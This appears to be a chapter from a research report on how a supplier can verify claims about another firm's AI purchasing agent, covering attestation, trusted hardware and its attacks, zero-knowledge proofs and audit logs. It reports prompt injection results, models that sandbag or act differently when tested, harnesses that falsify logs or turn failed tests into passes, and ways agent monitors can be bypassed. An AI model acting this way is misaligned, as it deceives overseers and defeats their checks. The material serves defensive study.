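The other attacks included stolen and expired certificates, replayed requests, and one organisation telling another to alter its own records. Other parts of the design dealt with most of these. With all the blocking checks switched on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent. That figure includes some results Nguyen and Husain inferred without running the trials. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

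The defences stopped only 52 per cent of prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. They stopped 32 per cent of attempts to combine private data from two offices. About the same shares of these attacks failed with no defences, because the attacks leave the approved model, tools and prompt in place.

The perfect scores in the table are unsurprising, since each attack changes something the monitor compares. A comparison of module and function names would probably miss an edit to the function's code that kept both names. The checks are also unsigned and run in the same process as the agent, so anyone who controls the machine can defeat them. The monitor checks only the first agent a request reaches, so if that agent passes the work on, nobody checks the next agent's configuration.

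The simulation also had each organisation check its own agents. In the bearings case, the supplier's monitor would examine the agent that answers the order, not the one that sent it. The software package Nguyen and Husain released does let a recipient check the sender. The sender's certificate authority puts the approved values into the agent's identity token, and the machine running the agent signs a report of the current values for each request. A compromised machine could still sign a false report. The published results come from the simulation, not the package.

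### Evaluation results as claims

The supplier may also want to know how well the agent performs. A claim such as "The agent filled in 94 per cent of test orders correctly" holds only for a named version and configuration of the agent, on a named test and date. If the software firm then rewords the system prompt, the score applies to a configuration that is no longer running.

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a credential for such scores. The issuer tests the agent and signs the result as a Verifiable Credential. Their example gives an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on version 0.2.1 of AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents. The overall score is the average of four scores, including 0.75 for using tools in a web shop and 0.68 for operating a computer. The credential also has a link to the full report and a digest of the test data. The digest starts like that of an empty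 file, so it is presumably a placeholder.

The example has no test date and no digest of the model or configuration. It attaches the score to the agent's identifier, which can stay the same when the manufacturer replaces the model, so the agent could keep its score of 0.785 even after being completely rebuilt. If the issuer added digests of the weights, system prompt and tools, the supplier could compare them with those in the attestation record.

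The Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft for financial firms that Hsu and colleagues circulated in September 2026, ties results to conditions much more closely. Each Profile is a claim that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for the kinds of action and under the controls it lists. For the purchasing agent, a Profile might cover machine-parts orders that a named person approves, and exclude payments. The agent must also meet certain minimum safety conditions, however good its average performance.

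A Profile lists the source of every important field: a measurement, the running configuration, a signed document, a named owner's word, or nothing. This comes close to giving the basis for each claim, which EAT, TRACE, Verifiable Credentials and in-toto don't do. At Level 1, the firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. If a policy document specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows changes, a Level 1 Profile records the conflict, and a Level 2 test shows what the agent can actually do.

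Hsu and colleagues also judge human approval by what the approvers do. If they accept everything without reading it, the Profile has to class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. To test whether approvers are checking proposals, the firm can slip incorrect ones into the queue, count how many the approvers catch, and block the rest before they take effect.

The draft's sample Profiles last one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. The scheme is still a proposal, and it is unclear how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent.

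### Running an evaluation inside protected hardware

A supplier that relies on a score also has to trust whoever ran the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce the need for this trust by running the test in a TEE. Their design also lets the provider keep its weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor keep its questions secret from the provider, which might otherwise train the model on them. An audit has four steps:

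1. The TEE starts from published software, creates a key pair and signs a report that covers both the software and the public key.
2. The provider and the auditor check the report. The provider then uses the key to send its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts everything, computes the digests and runs the test.
4. The TEE signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, program and questions to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.

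When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that the loaded weights match the digest of the audited weights. It then signs each answer together with the audit score, so the user can verify that the answer came from the model that received the score.

The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The TEE had no graphics processor (GPU), which made the test slow and expensive.

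| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, inside a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the ordinary processor without a TEE. In the table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The TEE only roughly doubled the cost, and the rest came from running on a processor instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with a GPU that supports TEEs, but they did not build that version.

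They had limited memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, which ran on the GPU with a different context size. Their protocol lets a provider audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. The gap in accuracy is a reason for caution, as is the research Sharif cites on models that turn malicious only after compression. The prototype also tested a model without a system prompt or tools. To evaluate the purchasing agent, the auditor would have to include the agent's own prompt and tools.

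### Agents that add tools, keep memories or recognise tests

If the purchasing agent connects to a currency converter at 11:00, a list of its tools made at 08:00 is no longer correct. Hsu and colleagues observe that published designs for deploying agents safely assume a fixed list of tools. For platforms on which agents pick tools as they work, they propose certifying a limit on which tools an agent can use. The agent may choose only from a closed, versioned registry, and the platform's software blocks all other tools and records which ones each session could use. An attestation record could then contain the registry's digest and the claim that the agent can't load any tool outside the registry. That claim stays true after 11:00 if the converter was already in the registry, but it is false if the agent can load even one outside tool. If the agent can write and run its own programs, a list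 of tools reveals little about what it can do, and the supplier should ask which accounts and networks those programs can reach.

Persistent memory is harder to cover. The agent might have stored a note in October that one seller always has the best prices, and that seller might have planted it. A digest of the memory changes with every order, so a changed digest doesn't show whether someone planted a note or the agent just recorded an order.

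Xu and colleagues describe a way to check that two parties have the same record of their conversation. Each party computes a digest of the conversation so far, and the agent signs its own. If the digests differ, one side has lost or altered something. The calculation takes only milliseconds, even for 40 megabytes of text. But a supplier can check only its own conversation with the agent, not the agent's memory of other sellers. A match also shows only that the agent's software has the text, not that the model uses it.

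Schnabl and colleagues avoid the problem by starting every session on a fresh virtual machine with no stored data. The manufacturer could similarly start each run from a reviewed copy of the memory and put that copy's digest in the record. The agent would then carry new memories into later runs only after someone had reviewed them.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, the purchasing agent might ask for approval whenever the supplier's name looks invented and skip it on real orders. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A TEE doesn't solve this, because it would sign an accurate score for misleading behaviour. Hsu and colleagues list test recognition as an open problem. Their benchmark would use hidden scenarios that change regularly. This makes it harder to prepare for particular questions but doesn't stop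 a model from noticing the test.

Evidence from real work helps more. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that uses both artificial tests and traces of actual runs to check whether agents keep to their declared capabilities. The supplier can also give more weight to limits that don't depend on how the model behaves. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, two models never resisted the prompt injection and another resisted it 93 per cent of the time, but the check for a changed system prompt worked on all five models. If software outside the model blocks every unapproved order above 10,000 euros, that limit also holds whether or not the agent detects that it is being tested.

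## Evidence from hardware

Two claims in the example record, the digests of the weights and the policy file, depend on a measurement made on the cloud host's machine. If ordinary software had reported these digests, anyone who controlled the machine could have made the software report the expected values. Hardware evidence comes from parts of the machine that are much harder for the operator to change.

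### Measured boot

Measured boot uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. As a computer starts, each piece of software computes the digest of the next piece and sends it to the chip before handing over control. Nothing measures the first piece, so the verifier has to trust whoever made it.

The chip keeps the results in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into them, but it can ask the chip to update a register with the formula

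*new value = H(old value || measurement)*

where || means joining the two values end to end. The registers return to a fixed starting value only when the computer restarts, so a single register can cover any number of components.

A simplified version shows why order matters. The register starts at 0, and *H* is replaced by a calculation that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. A guardrail program has the measurement 12, and the agent's program has 35.

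| Loading order | After the first program | After the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, then agent | 12 | 12 × 7 + 35 = 119, which becomes 19 |
| Agent, then guardrail | 35 | 35 × 7 + 12 = 257, which becomes 57 |

The machine loads the same two programs in both cases, but the final value shows that in the second case the agent could act before the guardrail started.

The formula also stops a malicious program from hiding. By the time the program runs, its digest is already in the register. It can add more measurements, but nobody knows a practical way to find one that restores the expected value if the register uses SHA-256.

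The chip reports its state by signing the register values with a key that it holds. The computer also sends a log of the individual measurements, because the signed values alone would let the verifier detect a change but not identify it. The verifier checks the signature, applies the formula to the log to confirm that the result matches the signed values, and compares each log entry with its reference value.

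Measured boot records what the machine loaded, but it doesn't protect the software afterwards. An administrator at the cloud host could still alter the agent's memory while it runs, and the registers would stay the same.

### Trusted execution environments

A TEE adds that protection. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the versions built into many cloud servers, each protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. For the purchasing agent, the process could work like this:

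1. The host supplies the virtual machine's starting software. The processor's trusted firmware hashes this software as it loads and stores the result, called the launch measurement.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host can't read, and restricts the host's access to it.
3. A loader inside the virtual machine reads the weights from disk, computes their digest and records it before starting the model.
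4. The agent creates its key pair inside the virtual machine and requests a report. The processor signs the launch measurement, its firmware version and a short field that the software can fill in.
5. The verifier traces the signature to the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the reference values.

The third step is needed because the weights usually aren't part of the starting software, so the launch measurement covers the loader but not the model. If the verifier checked only the launch measurement, the manufacturer could run a genuine loader with a different model. The verifier also needs the digest that the loader recorded, and must be able to confirm from the loader's code that it always hashes the file it uses.

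### Tying an order to a measurement

A report about the machine doesn't yet say anything about the bearings order. The software can connect the two by filling the free field with

*d = H(H(order) || nonce)*

where the nonce comes from the supplier. The supplier recomputes *d* from the order it received. The values differ if someone has altered the order or attached an old report with a different nonce. The same method works for a complete attestation record. The field can also hold a digest of the agent's public key, which then lets the agent sign many orders on the strength of one report.

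Sokolov used this method in the experiment with an emulated TPM and a stand-in for the model's digest. The four cases received these verdicts:

| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left the platform in its good state and used a fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | Changed the stand-in digest, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested |
| C | Replayed the report from case A against a new nonce | Expired |
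| Binding | Presented a forged outcome with the report from case A | Rejected before any verdict |

The agent's action was also invented, and the verifier didn't check a chip maker's endorsement.

Sokolov's scheme also includes a separate verdict on whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or impossible to classify, which gives nine possible combinations with the three platform verdicts. The experiment covered only authorised actions, so Case B represents a validly approved order from an agent running the wrong model.

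A TPM signs whatever digest it receives with a request. If another program on the machine can request a signature, it can attach a digest of its own order to a good measurement. The verifier therefore needs to know that only the measured agent software could have supplied the digest.

The report ties this order to this state of the machine. Even then, rerunning the model might not produce the same order, because models often choose their words partly at random.

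### Protecting models on graphics processors

Large models usually run on GPUs, which a processor's TEE doesn't cover by itself. NVIDIA offers a confidential-computing mode on its H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this mode works with Intel TDX. The GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its connection to the processor and produces its own signed report. The verifier checks this report together with the TDX report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. When a model uses several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them.

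Measurements of how much confidential computing slows inference vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports a modest loss of speed on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss on Google Cloud. The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput.

| Study | Set-up | Throughput lost |
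|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | Language models on H100 GPUs | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B on one H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 (a Blackwell GPU), tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 on four or eight B200s, tuned software | About 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, untuned software | About 35–39% |
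| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report speed gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower, protected speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token.

Software settings explain much of the range. Encrypting the command adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation with about 181 such pieces. Protection made the step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the pieces separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. But even a 40 per cent loss would hardly matter for an agent that places a few orders a day.

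Meta uses TEEs in Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. The user's phone checks the server's evidence so that it sends messages only to approved software in a genuine TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a weakness in the protocol behind such checks. A client can verify a legitimate server and still send its encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. For the supplier, a genuine report doesn't guarantee that the machine it describes is the one at the other end of the connection.

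### Trusting the maker, the reference values and the program

Anyone relying on hardware evidence has to trust the chip maker and its keys instead of the operator. AMD processors derive the keys that sign their reports from a secret seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers extracted this seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. Someone with the seed from a chip could sign a report that falsely listed the chip's firmware as the latest version.

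The verifier also has to check the firmware version in genuine reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, an advisory about a different flaw, lists the lowest safe version for each processor family. A verifier that checked only the signature would accept machines that still have the flaw. Outsiders can't easily look for such flaws in advance. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

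Reference values are a more routine problem. The software firm has to publish the expected measurement and update it with every release, or the verifier will reject a correctly updated agent. Outsiders also must be able to build the same file from the published source code. Otherwise they can check that the agent runs the firm's official version but not what that version does. Many build tools insert dates or folder names into their output, so two builds of the same source code can have different digests. Once the files match, the expected measurement is easier to compute. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists in its references a public tool that computes the launch measurement a virtual machine should produce.

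Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the measurements of the service's software in a transparency log, and the user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. This works well because Apple controls the device, the server and the software. The bearings supplier, by contrast, would have to gather reference values from several firms.

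A program can match its reference value and still behave badly. For example, an attacker who exploits a bug after the program has loaded doesn't change its launch measurement. In *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, an individual IETF draft that expired in October 2026, Damodaran (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a TPM or similar chip, but warns that the scheme doesn't detect prompt injection or a change of weights after enrolment. Damodaran calls a valid attestation a "false signal" of continuity if the agent's behaviour has drifted.

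*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) also points out that attested software can take unauthorised actions. In its design, a gateway signs a decision for every action, and a validator rejects any history in which an action lacks permission or follows a refusal. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. For the design to work, only the component that carries out approved actions can have the necessary credentials.

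### Attacks on protected hardware

Since 2025, researchers have broken the protection of current Intel and AMD servers in several ways. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of computer memory.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025), DDR4 | Protected data stays secret | Physical access to the server's memory | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
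| TEE.fail (October 2025), DDR5 | Protected data, including signing keys, stays secret | Physical access and control of the host's software | Intel called it out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |
| DDRop (September 2026), DDR5 | The processor always reads the latest data | One brief physical visit and control of the host's software | Researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing |
| Mior (November 2026), AMD SEV-SNP | The host can't read or change a protected virtual machine | Control of the host's software and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD released firmware in August and planned a further update for December |

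In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. This is especially serious for attestation because an attacker with such a key can sign reports for software that has no protection at all. The team also passed off an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, so the GPU's evidence didn't make up for the processor's. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

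*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical, and an observer can learn from the repetition. Intel's older technology for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. The server version protects up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

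Intel stood by its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD has made exceptions, though. It released fixes for another flaw that required physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while maintaining that the attack was outside its threat model.

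Another gap is that the processor can decrypt old data from memory without detecting that newer data should have replaced it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this gap and $159 worth of parts to make a rogue virtual machine on an Intel server report the launch measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's stronger, optional memory protection doesn't prevent this forgery.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes Mior as a software-only attack, which means it doesn't require tampering with the memory modules. AMD's threat model covers an attacker who controls the host's software and start-up firmware, so AMD couldn't call the attack out of scope. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. They tested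 only one chip, an EPYC 9135, but think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

How much these attacks matter to the supplier depends on who has access to the machine. A large cloud company guards its data centres, and its staff have little reason to forge a bearings order. If the manufacturer runs the agent on a server in its own basement, it has physical access to the hardware that is supposed to back up its claims, so the supplier should treat the hardware report as only somewhat stronger than the manufacturer's word.

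One remedy is to accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain services are introducing such lists or location checks. Someone still has to vouch for where each processor is.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let the provider prove which model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment *c*, a short value that fixes the weights *θ* without revealing them. For an input *x* and an answer *y*, it then proves that it knows weights for which

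*Commit(θ) = c* and *f(θ, x) = y*

where *f* is the model's calculation. If the provider had used other weights or changed the answer, it could not in practice produce a valid proof. The supplier still needs a trustworthy statement that *c* belongs to quill-2-purchasing. The proof also doesn't show that the agent sent the model's answer unchanged, or that the answer was sensible.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. The figures below for zkLLM, an early proof system for language models, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025). *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives the figure for zkPyTorch. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured GPT-2 Large, which is about a tenth the size of the smallest model in the other papers.

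| Model | Proof system | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Tested in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 526 seconds for 16 tokens of input |
| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Llama-3 8B | zkPyTorch | 150 seconds per token |
| Llama-2-13B | zkLLM | 803 seconds per pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for commitments |

The tests used different machines and units, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. At 150 seconds per token, a 200-token order would take more than eight hours to prove. In the audit experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, an ordinary GPU produced about 200 tokens a second from a similar model, so proving an answer takes roughly 30,000 times as long as generating it. The 7B proof was much quicker to check, taking 2.4 seconds, and was only 183 kilobytes long.

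Adding processors helps only up to a point. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure that can't yet replace ordinary high-volume services.

Checking only part of the calculation is much faster. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a path through the network for the client to check. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the weights.

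*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to whole layers of a model and reports a single run on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters. If a checker picks *k* of a model's *L* layers at random, it has a *k/L* chance of catching one altered layer, so checking 8 of 80 layers would catch it only 10 per cent of the time. Replacing the entire model would normally alter every layer, so any sample should expose it. The provider must not be able to influence the choice of layers, or it could keep trying until the sample missed the one it had changed.

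## Self-assertion and independent attestation

Hardware can support the two measured claims in the example record. The other four rely on statements by the manufacturer, the model provider or an auditor. The supplier's trust in each party should depend on what that party could know and what it would gain from a false statement.

### Who vouches, and what they can know

| Who vouches | Example | Main reason for doubt |
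|---|---|---|
| The agent | The order message mentions that a manager approved it | The operator controls the agent's instructions, and a malicious message can change its answers |
| The operator | The manufacturer names the duty manager | It wants the supplier to accept the order |
| The developer or model provider | The provider names the parent model | It wants to sell the product it is describing |
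| An auditor that the operator hires | The auditor reports that people approve large orders | It wants the manufacturer to hire it again |
| An auditor that others choose | A trade association assigns and pays the auditor | It may see only what the manufacturer shows it |
| A public authority | The company register lists who may sign for the manufacturer | It has only the facts that companies must report, and they may be out of date |

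Independence from the manufacturer generally increases down the table. The first two rows are self-assertions, because the agent is the manufacturer's own software. The provider's statement is harder to classify, because the manufacturer doesn't control the provider, but the provider is describing its own product and may prefer not to mention a base model that buyers distrust.

Independent attestation is useful only if the attester can find out the fact. A public authority, for example, cannot know which weights an agent loaded this morning.

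| Claim | Who can know it at first hand | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights are running | Whoever controls the cloud host's machine | Judge the hardware's signed report |
| Which model they came from | The provider that trained them | Compare the weights of the two models |
| What data went into training | The provider | Repeat part of the training |
| Who may stop the agent | The manufacturer | Ask for a drill and see whether the agent stops |
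| How well the agent scores on a test | Whoever ran the test | Run the test again on the same version |
| Whether a person approved every large order | Possibly no single party | Compare logs kept by different parties |
| Whether the approver understood the order | The approver | Slip in incorrect orders and count how many the approver catches |

### When the operator's word is enough

The supplier can test the duty manager's address itself, so it doesn't need an auditor to confirm it. The manufacturer also has a good reason to get the address right, since it would otherwise have to pay for whatever a faulty agent kept ordering.

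A supplier can also accept the manufacturer's own word for a promise that carries liability. For example, the manufacturer might sign the statement "We will pay for every order signed with this key, up to 50,000 euros." An auditor has little to check, because the signature itself creates the commitment. The supplier only needs to know that the signer may bind the company and that the company can pay. It may then not care which model picks the quantities. But money can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leaked price list.

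The supplier can usually believe the manufacturer's admissions too. The manufacturer gains nothing, for example, by falsely stating that nobody reviews orders below 10,000 euros. Self-assertion is weakest for claims that make the manufacturer look careful and that the supplier can't easily test, such as "a person approves every large order".

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues work out what it would take to check a claim of this kind. Their conditions for an auditable claim (a fixed policy, scope and decision rule, and records with named writers) come from the ones accountants use before they accept an assurance engagement. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy:

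- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach is a missing approval, the log of approvals must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records capture every action the claim covers, and each action followed the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

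Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's digest before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments.

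Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, the authorization server records grants in another, and the mail gateway records deliveries in the third.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree, and the server recorded a person's approval four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy, but the claim covers the others too |
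| C | For another, someone clicked to confirm in the agent's own window, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry for a third email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log is intact and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

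State D differs from C because the lost log may have contained an approval. Reporting a violation would therefore be a mistake, although losing the log is itself a failure. In state E, the signature shows that the three entries are authentic but not that a fourth is missing.

Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching, without running an agent. They haven't tested the method either, but they suggest planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

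The same chapter warns against taking an evaluation score at face value, even when an outsider can reproduce it exactly. Zhao and colleagues reran a benchmark for tools that flag agents with more access than they need. A set of five rules scored 0.654 out of 1, but a trivial rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six data sources, the trivial rule scored slightly higher.

### Why the operator's own log can't support the claim

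Suppose the manufacturer claims that a named person approved every order above 10,000 euros in March. As proof, it supplies the agent's signed log, which lists two such orders, both with approvals. The log would look the same whether the agent placed only those two orders or also placed a third, unapproved order that its software left out.

An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both histories. If *R(w)* stands for the records in history *w* and *f* for the auditor's rule, then

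*R(w₁) = R(w₂)* implies *f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂))*

A rule that never errs has to return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. This holds for a log of any length, since the software could always have left out one more order. Records written only by the audited party can therefore never support a claim that every action complied.

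Protecting the log better doesn't change this. A signature shows who supplied the entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the previous one, so an outsider who holds a recent digest can detect later edits. Both checks pass in either case, because the third order was never logged.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for approvals. If only the manufacturer records them, or if an independent record omits the amount, the records are always consistent with nobody having approved a given order at its price. Contradicting the claim that orders were approved is much easier, because it takes only one unapproved order and a complete log of the approvals granted.

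The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents one.
- Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval under someone's account, that person gave it.

The last assumption fails if the agent can use a saved password to log in as the head of purchasing. The second assumption depends on who counts as independent. In the email case, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, so other teams at the same firm can act as independent writers. That may satisfy the firm's own management. But the bearings supplier sees the purchasing and IT departments as the same party, the manufacturer, so for the supplier a log from one is weak support for a claim by the other.

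The supplier has one independent record, its own order book, which lists every order the agent placed with it. The supplier can use it to test a claim about those orders if it can also get a trustworthy log of approvals. For orders placed elsewhere, an auditor could compare the agent's log with the manufacturer's bank statements. Even an independent record isn't always enough, because the agent may have a way to act that the record doesn't capture.

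An issuer can state such limits. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which relies on this result, describes evidence records for changes to public registers. Each record lists the claims it supports and those it doesn't. The manufacturer could similarly write beside its approval claim that the log doesn't rule out unrecorded orders.

### A second log outside the agent's software

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second log helps. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, but a separate log kept outside aider's control exposed every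 falsehood.

The hash chain was bound to fail, since aider sealed each false entry as it wrote it. The outside log's perfect score also came from an easy test, because the researchers knew what to look for. Half of the falsehoods were inventions, which Zhao and colleagues assume don't occur. Their proof still holds without that assumption, because giving the manufacturer more freedom to lie can't make its log more convincing. But a verdict of "contradicted" becomes less certain if it relies on the manufacturer's own entries.

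The outside log records everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs that run and the files that change. A program compares the two logs. Entries missing from the harness's log are omissions, and entries that appear only in the harness's log were invented or altered.

In a harder test, the program examined unfamiliar logs one at a time and caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers widened its list of exceptions. They then fixed all the rules before running agents on a model from another company. This time the program caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Its check for omissions also found gaps that nobody had planted. In 19 of its 28 runs, the coding agent SWE-agent rejected a model's reply, for example because it contained several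 tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading didn't make up for the lack of a second log. One AI examiner spotted 49 per cent of altered logs and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of unaltered ones. Another spotted 85 per cent but wrongly suspected 42 per cent. Human readers, voting in groups of three, spotted 37 per cent of altered logs. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

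The design assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. In the bearings case, that could be the manufacturer, the party the supplier has doubts about. The model provider can help if it keeps its own copies of requests and answers. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. A TEE could also protect the log from the manufacturer.

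The provider's copy cannot expose a false result that the harness also sent to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers set up a program to change a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of model traffic then contained the same false pass as the log. The log of running programs still exposed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide, because the test program had reported an error code when it finished. All the tasks in the study had a seven-minute limit, so it is unclear how well the comparison works for agents that run for days.

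### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can know the facts and still misreport them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The rules already limited how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

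The experiment covered 473 plants. In each of two regions, the researchers randomly put half the plants under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

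Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under the two systems, so better auditors alone can't explain it. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

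Because the researchers introduced the four parts together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. For example, who pays may matter less than the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

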